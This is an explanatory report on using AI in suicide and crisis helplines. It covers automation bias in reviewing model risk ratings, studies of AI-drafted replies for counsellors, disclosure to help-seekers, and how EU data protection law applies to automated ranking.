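
When the counsellor and the model rate each conversation separately, every answered conversation has two chances of being rated correctly. No other live arrangement provides this. The second rating helps less if the counsellor and the model miss the same people.

If a model misses 10% of 1,000 high-risk conversations, it misses 100. If a reviewer also misses 10%, and her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will miss 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1% of the high-risk conversations. But if she misses half of the conversations that the model missed, together they miss 50, or 5%.

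A helpline can't work out how much protection a second reader gives from the accuracy of each reader alone. Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 conversations with people at risk, and a reviewer also misses 100 of the 1,000. The reviewer's misses might include 10 of the conversations the model missed, or 50 of them. Her overall miss rate would be 10% either way, so the helpline has to count the people whom both missed.

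The model and the reviewer will inevitably miss some of the same cases because some people, like the 13-year-old girl in the Beijing study, never say that they want to die. A model trained on counsellors' past ratings may also learn to miss the same signs they did. Seeing the model's rating first can lead the reviewer to repeat its mistakes, which the helpline can prevent by hiding that rating until she has made her own.

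Separate ratings also create work for the supervisor. Suppose the counsellor and the model each wrongly flag 10% of the conversations that are not high-risk, again independently. They will disagree on about 18% of all conversations. Out of 10,000 Hangzhou calls, the supervisor would settle about 1,800 disagreements, and fewer than 25 of them would involve high risk. Real counsellors may raise far fewer false alarms. If they don't, the supervisor could start with the conversations that the counsellor rated low and the model scored very high.

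### Accepting a wrong rating

A reviewer who sees the model's rating first may simply agree with it. This tendency is called automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it leads to: people act on wrong advice, or they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

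| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap may exist because good suggestions helped the radiologists, not only because wrong ones misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* separates these effects by comparing the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. It reports that correct advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without any. Many helplines rely on volunteers, who may be closer to the inexperienced radiologists than to the experts.

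A counsellor has an advantage over a radiologist because she can ask the person. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a clinical trial in which researchers did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This suggests that the doctors weren't just copying its assessments, but the analysis did not examine what they did when the chatbot was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a helpline would need to measure it among its own staff.

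The second kind of error, failing to act without a prompt, matters more for people like Callum if the model rates their risk as low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld its less reliable predictions and left those decisions to clinicians. This undid part of the harm from wrong predictions. However, clinicians who were told that the AI had withheld a prediction missed significantly more true cases. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Helpline staff could easily read a missing flag the same way.

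### Ignoring a correct flag

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that frequent pop-ups and false alarms had led to alert fatigue, in which hospital staff stop paying attention to alerts. Staff wanted fewer and less disruptive alerts, and more control over which ones they received.

Making alerts less intrusive isn't a simple solution. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at a US medical centre. A model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up or a small icon in the patient's file.

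| Result | Pop-up (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 22% | 4% |

Almost all clinicians ignored the icon. Most didn't act on the pop-up either, and nearly half of those who said they would assess the patient left no record of doing so. Assessments were still more common with the pop-up than in the previous year, when notes recorded one in 8% of comparable visits.

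The clinicians who ignored the alerts may have had good reason to. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but their medical records showed none in either group. Records can miss attempts, and assessments might have prevented some, though almost nobody in the icon group was assessed. Clinicians who keep seeing warnings that aren't followed by an attempt learn to discount later ones. Walsh and colleagues showed that a pop-up changes what clinicians do, but not that it protects patients.

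### Whether explanations help reviewers

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help supervisors reject bad ratings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people over-rely on AI, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance because they made checking the output easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

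This suggests judging an explanation by how long it takes to check. If a flag links to Callum's message about Saturday, the supervisor can read that message and the ones around it in a few seconds. A fluent paragraph about "escalating hopelessness with limited protective factors" doesn't direct her to any message, so she has to read the whole conversation or accept the assessment unchecked, and when she is busy she will probably accept it.

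### Rating before seeing the model's answer

According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on AI when they have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. That doesn't always make them more accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to work with them. Some doctors consulted the AI from the start, while others wrote down their own answers first.

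Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary reference material. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it usually helped.

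If a helpline's model is more accurate than its counsellors, having them rate risk before they see the model's rating might similarly make the final ratings no more accurate on average. The helpline would still have a record of each counsellor's initial judgement. Without it, the helpline can't tell whether a counsellor reached the same rating as the model independently or deferred to it.

The counsellor and the model each have to assess risk independently of the other. Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI seemed to rely on the doctors' answers when it received them with the case, even though it had been told to analyse the case by itself first. This is another reason to keep the counsellor's notes out of the model's input.

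It is easy to have the counsellor and the model rate risk separately after a conversation, because counsellors already record a level of risk. The software just needs to hide the model's rating until the counsellor has filed one. During a conversation, hiding a flag about somebody in immediate danger would be indefensible. The software should send the flag to the supervisor immediately and open it at the relevant messages, so that the supervisor reads what the person wrote before seeing the score.

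### Auditing the conversations nobody flagged

Someone also has to read conversations that the model rated low-risk, and a small random sample will find very few of the high-risk calls it missed. In the Hangzhou example, a model with 90% sensitivity leaves about 8,900 of 10,000 calls unflagged, about 13 of them high-risk. An auditor who read 200 unflagged calls at random would have about a one in four chance of finding a high-risk one.

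If an auditor reads 300 unflagged calls and finds no high-risk ones, the true rate among unflagged calls could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, the model would have missed 89 callers among the 8,900 and found 112, a sensitivity of only 56%.

Auditors will find more misses by looking where they are likely. They can start with conversations that the model scored just below the threshold, those that ended with an emergency intervention despite a low rating, and those after which the person came back within days in a worse state. They should also keep a small random sample, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of miss that people have already thought of. Auditors should make their own ratings before they see the model's, for the same reason that counsellors should.

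### Time, authority and a record of disagreements

Supervisors need enough time to judge whether an automated risk assessment is wrong. Laws may require human oversight, but a supervisor who has to check 165 long conversations in a shift cannot review them properly. The helpline should decide how many flagged conversations a supervisor can read carefully, then set the flagging threshold and the number of supervisors to match.

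Reviewers need permission to disagree with the model. Dismissing a flag is riskier for them than confirming one, so managers should review a sample of confirmed flags as well as dismissed ones. A reviewer's decision on an emergency intervention should stand even when the model rates the risk higher, unless a more senior person reads the conversation and overrules the decision.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends keeping the reviewer active, for example by requiring documented confirmation before an AI recommendation enters the record. Clicking a single "confirm" button would soon become a habit. Selecting the message that persuaded them would take reviewers a little longer, but it's hard to do without reading the conversation.

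The helpline should then log the first human rating, the model's rating and the final decision. It needs all three to calculate how often counsellors abandon a correct judgement because the model gave a wrong one, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists. For example, if counsellors were right and the model wrong in 40 conversations, and the counsellors changed their ratings to match the model in 12, the rate would be 30%. The helpline can also use the log to calculate how often the model's rating led counsellors to correct a mistake. Both numbers matter when deciding whether to keep the model.

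The total number of overrides is harder to interpret. If supervisors never override the model, its ratings may be excellent, or the supervisors may have stopped reading the conversations. A helpline can find out by adding invented conversations with deliberately wrong ratings to its training exercises, including some in which a person in danger is not flagged.

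## Counsellors working with AI-drafted replies

A draft reply is harder to judge than a risk rating, which a supervisor can check against the transcript. A reply has no single right answer, and because the help-seeker is waiting, the counsellor has a few seconds to decide whether it is safe and suits that person.

### From conversation to draft

A tool that drafts replies for a counsellor to send, edit or discard is often called a copilot. In the simplest arrangement, the counsellor clicks a button, the software sends the conversation and the helpline's guidance to a language model, and a draft appears in a separate panel. Nothing reaches the help-seeker until the counsellor presses send.

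The model can base its draft only on what the software sends. If the software sends only the last ten messages, the model might suggest that Callum use the weekend to rest, because it didn't receive his first text, which mentioned Saturday. *CARE*, which was built on chats from the Israeli helpline Sahar, avoids this by giving the model the complete conversation. Its developers selected conversations with documented success and turned each counsellor's reply into a training example, with everything before it as the input. They then compared the model's suggestions with what expert counsellors had written, including whether the two had the same supportive purpose. A close match is reassuring, but a good reply can differ greatly from the expert's, and the comparison can't show how the person would have responded.

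### A copilot on an Indian WhatsApp hotline

The best evidence from routine use comes from a free WhatsApp hotline in India run by the Vandrevala Foundation, which added a copilot to its chat software on 8 March 2025. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the copilot over the next seven months. The researchers also surveyed 56 counsellors, interviewed 20 and watched eight sessions of live work. Managers encouraged counsellors to use the copilot but did not require it.

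In the survey, 98.2% of counsellors rated the tool helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3% said they were likely to keep using it. Most also said that it helped them frame sentences (83.9%), made them more efficient (80.4%) and reduced their stress (78.6%). Only 53.6% agreed that the change suited their own approach to counselling.

The interviews suggest why a counsellor handling three conversations at once might want a draft. One counsellor said that she tended to speed up and forget the empathy, and that the copilot reminded her. Another hadn't noticed that a client's husband was absent until a draft mentioned it, which changed her view of the whole case. A draft that mentioned Callum's access to the means at work could help his counsellor even if she used none of its wording.

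Counsellors complained mostly about quality. Without being asked specifically about these problems, 23.2% of survey respondents mentioned repetitive drafts and 17.9% mentioned drafts that missed the context. Some counsellors said the copilot proposed coping strategies before the person had a chance to talk. Others reported blank or slow responses, and less accurate drafts when they were handling several conversations at once, which is when they would have the least time to notice a mistake.

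### What counsellors changed

Pham and colleagues examined 27,778 messages in which counsellors had substantially edited the draft. A language model sorted the edits into types, and the researchers checked a random subset. A message could have several types of edit. The examples in this table are invented.

| Edit | Share of edited messages | What it might look like with Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a question | 55.0% | Deleting "What would you like to focus on today?" |
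| Removing an empathy statement | 33.5% | Deleting "It takes real strength to share this" |
| Changing a question | 25.7% | Replacing "Is there anyone you can talk to?" with "Who will be with you on Saturday?" |
| Making the message more specific | 16.5% | Adding that he mentioned his brother |
| Adding an empathy statement | 7.5% | Adding "That sounds like an awful day to be on your own" |

Counsellors removed empathy statements more than four times as often as they added them, yet empathetic wording was the benefit they mentioned most in their own words. These findings are compatible, because a draft may remind a hurried counsellor to acknowledge someone's pain but contain too many sympathetic sentences. Counsellors may also have removed empathy statements to shorten long messages.

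Deleted questions are harder to interpret. Some counsellors said they cut early questions to build rapport and let the person lead. But the edit analysis doesn't separate high-risk conversations from the rest, so a deleted question could have been an unwanted prompt about hobbies or a necessary one about suicide. In the US text-counselling study described earlier, counsellors often left out risk questions, so a helpline should check which kind of question its own counsellors are deleting.

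A few enthusiasts may account for much of the data behind these percentages. Among the 28 counsellors the researchers interviewed or observed, two had each generated more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026, while seven had generated fewer than 100. The published counts and percentages also imply about 27,020 edited messages, not 27,778, though this makes little practical difference.

The study doesn't show that counsellors sent the other 70.5% of messages without much thought. That group includes both drafts that counsellors rejected outright and drafts that they sent almost unchanged, defined as those scoring above 0.9 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the final message. Rejecting a draft is the strongest sign of independent judgement, and counsellors may have read even the unchanged drafts carefully and found them suitable. To measure automation bias, a helpline would need to know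 how often counsellors send poor drafts.

### Disagreement over high-risk conversations

Counsellors disagreed most about how helpful the copilot was in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a bad message could do the most harm. Of the 56 people surveyed, 11 (19.6%) named this as the area where the copilot helped most, and 8 (14.3%) named it as the area where it helped least.

Overall, 67.9% of the counsellors agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe, but only 9 of the 20 with less than six months' experience did, compared with 29 of the other 36. One new volunteer, who dealt with one client at a time, said that in a high-risk case she could reply better by writing her own message than by waiting for the draft. A counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often handled three clients at once, valued the extra safety checks that the copilot suggested.

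These differences may have more to do with workload than with skill. A counsellor talking only to Callum can remember what he has said, and editing a draft would slow her down. A reminder that nobody has asked about his plan is more useful if she has two other conversations open. In both cases, the reminder is the valuable part of the draft, and the software could provide it without writing the reply.

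### Limits of the Indian study

The hotline sent the survey in April and May 2025, within three months of the launch, to the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month. The results therefore reflect early opinions and leave out counsellors who gave up on the tool sooner. Managers helped with recruitment, which may have discouraged criticism. The 98.2% also comes from a scale that favours positive answers, with "somewhat helpful" as its midpoint.

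The interview percentages should also be interpreted cautiously. Pham and colleagues chose interviewees to cover a wide range of users and non-users, not to represent the workforce, and counted a theme as present in an interview if any one of three coders found it.

The study did not measure outcomes for help-seekers. Counsellors could feel calmer and faster while help-seekers noticed no improvement or felt less understood. The study also did not time the work, so the efficiency gains are impressions.

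Several of the researchers declared financial interests in health or technology companies. Swaminathan, who co-led the study with two others, owned shares in three such companies, including Cerebral, whose crisis message detector was described earlier. Another co-author works for the foundation that runs the hotline. These interests are a good reason to want an independent evaluation, though they don't make the findings wrong, and the paper reports plenty of criticism from counsellors.

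Pham and colleagues also write that earlier work at the hotline found the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures. That finding would be more valuable than any of the survey results, but they give no reference for it and don't say what the measures were, who scored them or how large the improvements were. Until the hotline publishes those details, a helpline considering a copilot should give the claim little weight.

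### Whether counsellors lose skills

In the survey, 69.6% of counsellors said the copilot had improved their skills, and 7.1% disagreed. In the interviews, where people had time to reflect, 55% of interviewees raised concerns about losing skills. One had refused to use the copilot because she wanted to learn crisis counselling herself. Another expected to move from texts to phone calls, where the copilot would not draft replies, and worried that "I will not really be able to develop my own skills".

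People are poor judges of their own unassisted skill. A counsellor who sends better messages with a copilot may conclude that she has improved, even if the improvement would disappear without the software. Pham and colleagues cite research linking routine AI assistance to a decline in clinicians' unassisted skill, including an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Their own study did not track skills over time. A helpline could track them fairly cheaply by having counsellors complete a simulated conversation without the copilot before they start using it and again every few months.

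New counsellors can benefit most from a well-phrased example, but they also have the least experience to judge it by. If a new counsellor reads a draft before she has thought of a reply, she mostly practises choosing and editing. Asking her to write her own version first would preserve her practice in listening and composing, but would take time that a person in crisis may not have.

AI can help train counsellors outside live conversations. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Orney and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 90 novices to practise with a simulated client, either with or without automated feedback. Those who received feedback improved their listening skills, but those who only practised did not. New counsellors seem to need feedback on what to change, which a copilot that only supplies finished replies doesn't give.

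### Replies borrowed from past conversations

A tool can also offer material for a reply and leave the writing to the counsellor. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of one such tool at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. The tool searched 3,816 past chats that help-seekers had rated positively for the five moments closest in meaning to the current messages. It then showed the counsellor what a colleague had written at each of those moments, without generating any new text. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that counsellors would put the suggestions into their own words.

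The trial had 27 counsellors with the tool and 21 without it. After each shift, they rated how well they had handled difficult situations on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Replies took an average of 43.8 seconds with the tool and 47.3 seconds in ordinary conversations, which was also not a significant difference.

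The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned for 74 counsellors and got only 48, who completed 167 questionnaires. Confidence is also an indirect measure, since a good tool might make a counsellor less confident by showing her what she had been missing. Still, the Dutch trial, unlike the Indian survey, had a comparison group, and its results don't support the enthusiasm reported in the survey.

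The usage records suggest one reason for the disappointing results.

| Uses of the tool | Number |
|---|---|
| All uses with readable data | 180 |
| Excluding greetings and goodbyes | 152 |
| Also made at a suitable moment | 64 |
| Also produced a usable suggestion | 53 |

Counsellors often asked the tool for suggestions after they had replied, or while the help-seeker was still typing. They may have been testing the tool or checking their own answer against it. When they asked at a suitable moment, two of the researchers judged that 83% of the results contained something usable. Counsellors then copied the suggestion in 15 of the 53 cases, borrowed parts of it in 21 and wrote something different in 17. Salmi and colleagues suggest training counsellors to use the tool, or having it offer help automatically when a counsellor has not replied for some time.

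Conversations in which counsellors used the tool averaged 66 minutes, compared with 52 for the rest. Counsellors may have turned to it when a conversation was difficult, but they also had more chances to use it in a longer conversation.

A person wrote each borrowed reply for somebody in a similar situation, which is a clear advantage over generated replies. But the tool worked best on short, common messages and worst on long or personal ones. It would probably find a good reply to "I can't tell my parents" but have difficulty with a message about the anniversary of a brother's death. Borrowed replies also create a privacy problem that generated drafts avoid. The screen showed the three messages that came before each suggested reply in its original conversation, so that the counsellor could compare situations. Software had removed names and places, but if Callum's conversation were in such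 a collection, another counsellor could still read about the van and the carnival.

Ready-made wording can also be unhelpful in itself. For *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, an earlier study at the same helpline, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict whether people would score better on suicide risk factors after a chat. In the model, macros, which are pre-written messages that counsellors can insert, were associated with worse outcomes, and positive affirmations with better ones. The model predicted only 68% of outcomes correctly, and counsellors may use macros more in conversations that are already going badly. Unlike macros, a copilot's drafts can respond to what the person has said, though they don't always seem to, judging by the complaints about repetition in India.

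### Suggestions for improving a counsellor's own message

Other tools offer suggestions only after the counsellor has started writing. In 2021, Sharma, Lin and colleagues tested one such tool, HAILEY, with 300 members of TalkLife, an online peer support platform (*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, 2022; journal version 2023). HAILEY could suggest inserting a sentence or replacing one, for example changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" It predates today's language models, so the trial is mainly useful for showing how people responded to this kind of help.

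All the participants had brief training in empathy, then wrote replies to ten old posts. The researchers randomly gave 139 of them access to HAILEY. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies from this group 46.9% of the time and those from the group without it 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest as equal. Software that scores empathy from 0 to 6 gave the replies an average of 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it. This difference of about 0.3 points is the "19.6% increase" in the paper's abstract.

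People who said they found writing replies difficult gained most, scoring 1.25 without the tool and 1.74 with it. That nearly matched the 1.79 scored with the tool by people who reported no difficulty. But participants answered the question about difficulty at the end, so using HAILEY may have influenced their answers.

Of the participants whose usage the researchers could classify, only 2.6% consulted the tool for every post and always used its suggestions, while 22.4% never consulted it. Those who never did wrote the least empathetic replies, averaging 1.13. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool could have helped them. But that average is also well below that of the group that had no tool, so these participants may simply have put in less effort.

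The trial provides almost no evidence about crises, because the researchers filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm and no distressed person received any of the replies. Some participants also objected that the suggestions were worded as if the participants had been through the same experience as the person who wrote the post. On a helpline, a counsellor who sent such a reply would be making a false claim about their own life.

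A counsellor who gets feedback on her own words still does the thinking herself. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* proposes a similar check for suicide prevention chats, which might advise her to make a closed question open before she sends it. Pham and colleagues suggest replacing complete drafts with smaller prompts, or limiting how often counsellors can ask for a draft. Nobody has compared these designs with a full copilot on a working helpline. For high-risk conversations, smaller prompts seem the better starting point because they can point out an omission without giving the counsellor a whole message to approve.

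### When help-seekers suspect a machine

Some help-seekers suspect that they are talking to a machine even when no AI is involved. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) examined 75,777 conversations at the same Indian hotline between the end of May 2024 and March 2025, all of them, by their account, without AI assistance. Using a language model, they found 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the help-seeker raised the suspicion. The monthly rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

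The copilot launched during that last month, so the 2.6% is reliable only if the researchers excluded every assisted conversation. Some people may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the hotline's chats. Neither problem explains the earlier part of the rise, which probably reflects growing familiarity with chatbots.

Most people who asked whether their counsellor was human didn't say which they would prefer. Among those who did, 250 wanted a human and two wanted AI. Suspicion often followed unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long waits. Counsellors interviewed by Pham and colleagues thought that instant replies and perfect grammar also raised suspicion. A copilot could therefore reduce suspicion by helping a busy counsellor respond to what someone has said, or increase it by making her sound formulaic. Pham and colleagues don't give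 the rate of suspicion in conversations that used the copilot, which would settle this, but they report that 70% of interviewees cut back on the copilot after clients questioned whether they were human.

Young adults interviewed for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* also disliked replies that felt robotic or generic. Nearly all volunteers at Shout, the UK text helpline, have had a texter ask whether they are a machine, according to *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* (Greaves and Colucci, 2025). One interviewee said this happened especially to newer volunteers. She also observed that volunteers could follow the service's model perfectly and "get terrible feedback", so a copilot built mainly to follow the training manual may have the same problem.

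Greaves and Colucci interviewed 13 Shout volunteers and staff in May 2024 about an "artificial volunteer" that would hold whole conversations by itself. The interviewees worried most that kind words would mean little without a person who meant them. Some texters are moved that a stranger is giving up time for them at three in the morning, and one volunteer thought that not wanting to let that stranger down could help keep someone alive. Interviewees also thought a machine might suit people who feel ashamed or fear being a burden, and one volunteer thought it would be safer than leaving someone at risk in a four-hour queue.

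A copilot preserves some of what the volunteers valued, because a person still reads the messages and decides what to send. But it loses the main advantage they saw in AI, since someone too ashamed to talk to a human would still be talking to one. It is also uncertain whether the words count as the counsellor's own. One Indian counsellor said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences".

### Whether to tell help-seekers

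Whatever the law requires, a helpline has to decide what to tell people about AI drafting. Callum chose a service in which people answer, and he may give more weight to a sentence about his brother because he thinks a person wrote it for him. If software wrote it, he has a reasonable interest in knowing. The helpline may also be sending his messages to another company to produce the draft, which is another reason to tell him.

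It is also hard to keep AI drafting secret without deceiving help-seekers who ask about it. When help-seekers at the Indian hotline asked whether they were talking to AI, counsellors reassured them in 84.3% of cases, and over half of those people became less suspicious. When counsellors changed the subject instead, slightly more than half of the help-seekers kept asking, left or became frustrated. A direct answer seems to work better, although the comparison isn't a fair test because counsellors may have avoided the question with people who were already hostile. One counsellor answered, "I assure you; this is not ai!", which was true in that unassisted conversation but would be badly misleading from a counsellor who had just sent an AI-generated draft.

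Finding out later that AI helped write a message can be worse than knowing from the start. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, discusses the outcry over Koko, an online peer support service that sent people messages written with the help of GPT-3, an early large language model, without telling them. A similar scandal at one helpline could put people off others as well. Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, interviewed ten people aged 13 to 28, all with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, about supportive text messages from their clinics. The interviewees were generally wary of AI involvement, which they thought could feel impersonal, and wanted clinics to be open about any use of it.

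The argument against disclosure is that it could make the same words less helpful. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which people rated excerpts from therapy sessions and found the AI's text more empathetic than the human therapist's, but only until they learned that a machine had written it. The participants were judging transcripts, not asking for help, so the effect in a crisis could be smaller or larger. If disclosure made even a few people leave a conversation, some of them could be in danger.

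Disclosure can also be inaccurate. A notice that "this conversation uses AI" could lead Callum to think he is talking to a chatbot, when his counsellor has rewritten one draft and typed everything else herself. Labelling each message would be more exact, but it would interrupt the conversation, and there is no clear point at which an edited draft becomes her own message. Helplines don't disclose when a supervisor suggested a sentence or a counsellor used a script. A defender of copilots could say that the counsellor takes responsibility for every message she sends, even if she didn't write the first draft.

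That defence is convincing only if she reads and judges the drafts, which the help-seeker cannot check. It is also weakened by the difference between a supervisor, who has thought about Callum, and a model, which produces similar sympathy for everyone. The case for telling people is stronger, provided that the notice is short and makes clear that a person is present. Whakarongorau Aotearoa, the New Zealand provider, has adopted a related rule for its automated welcome service. According to a Microsoft customer story, people always know whether they are dealing with AI or a human. A copilot needs a different notice because the help-seeker is dealing with both.

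The opening message could say in one sentence that a trained person reads and answers every text and sometimes uses software to help with wording. If Callum asked, his counsellor could tell him the same thing and offer to stop using the software, so she would need to be able to turn it off for individual conversations. She should never have to deny using AI when she has used it. To find out whether the notice drives people away, a helpline could include it on randomly chosen days, then compare how many people leave early and how many ask whether they are talking to a machine on days with and without the notice.

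## What law and sector rules require

Few laws mention helplines, so a helpline has to work out which general rules on health data, automated decisions and AI apply to it. Suppose a charity runs a text helpline staffed by volunteer counsellors. A software vendor's model reads each opening message, estimates the risk of suicide and ranks the people waiting. Counsellors usually take the highest-ranked conversation. The charity's duties depend on where it works, who funds it and how closely its counsellors follow the ranking.

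### Legal grounds for using the messages

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to this queue. The charity is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is normally a processor, which may use the messages only on the charity's instructions. If the vendor trains its own product on the messages, as Loris did with US conversations, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

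Article 6 lists six legal grounds, including consent, protecting someone's life and legitimate interests. Protecting life clearly covers trying to trace someone who is attempting suicide. It is a weaker basis for ranking everyone who writes, because most are not in immediate danger. The charity would probably rely on legitimate interests, which means weighing its reasons against the interests of help-seekers, especially children.

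Article 9 is harder to satisfy. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and Callum's message about Saturday probably counts as health data because it reveals his state of mind. Explicit consent is one exception, but few people can give it properly in a crisis. Another covers life-saving uses, but only when a person is physically or legally unable to consent, and Callum can still answer a question. A third covers health and social care by or under professionals with a duty of secrecy, which suits a hospital's helpline better than one run by volunteers. The remaining possibility is a national law permitting the use for reasons of substantial public interest, so the answer can differ between EU countries.

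Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, including large-scale use of health data. The charity has to describe the ranking, justify it, and set out the risks and safeguards. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected, which could mean asking former help-seekers whether they would accept being ranked by software.

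### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A ruling on credit scores weakens one argument the charity might make, that its model makes no decisions because a counsellor opens every conversation.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the decisions. The German court handling the case worried that, if that were right, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had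 calculated the score.

The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, 2024). Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the article into three conditions: there must be a decision about a person, it must be solely automated, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

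Callum's place in the queue could well count as a decision about him. Whether that decision is solely automated depends on what the counsellors do. If the software assigns the next conversation to whoever is free, no person takes part in the ranking. If counsellors choose from a list, the charity has a better defence. Counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' study did not always take the top request. By contrast, the German court found that a poor SCHUFA score led to refusal in almost all cases. But a counsellor who chooses a lower request because she has experience with that subject still hasn't reviewed the ranking.

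A low ranking hardly matters on a quiet night, but during a surge it could make Callum give up waiting, which seems at least as serious as losing a loan.

If Article 22 does apply, the charity needs either explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, along with safeguards, because the ranking uses health data. The GDPR's introductory text adds that such decisions should not be made about children. That text is not binding, but it would worry a youth helpline. Article 22's restriction applies even if ranking shortens waits for people in danger.

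The most practical response is to give a person real control over the order of the queue. During a surge, a shift leader could read the opening messages and move people up or down. Reviewers often accept wrong ratings, so the charity should record the changes she makes. Without that record, it will have little evidence that her involvement is more than a formality.

### Explaining an automated decision

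People subject to an automated decision are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU clarified this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check.

The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The company did not have to publish its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

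A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its score, so sending them to Callum might not satisfy the words "actually applied". The charity could more safely tell him which text the model received, how its score was converted into a place in the queue, and whether a person changed the order. The Court also suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. The charity could run Callum's message several times with and without the mention of Saturday, then report the difference.

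The charity can do this only if the vendor cooperates and keeps the same version of the model available. The contract should require both, because otherwise the charity, like SCHUFA's lenders, would be relying on a score it could not explain. Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, Callum can request a copy of his personal data, which would normally include his risk rating.

### Messages sent under a code

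The charity may replace phone numbers with codes before sending messages to the vendor. This is pseudonymisation under data protection law. In September 2025, the CJEU considered in *EDPS v SRB* whether such data are still personal data for the organisation that receives them.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key that linked the two. The Court held that the opinions were personal data about the people who wrote them, but that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying someone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

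A vendor that receives only coded messages could therefore argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its copy. That argument is risky when the messages are free text. Callum's account of the van and the carnival could identify him without the key, and language models have made it possible to search for a person from such details with little effort.

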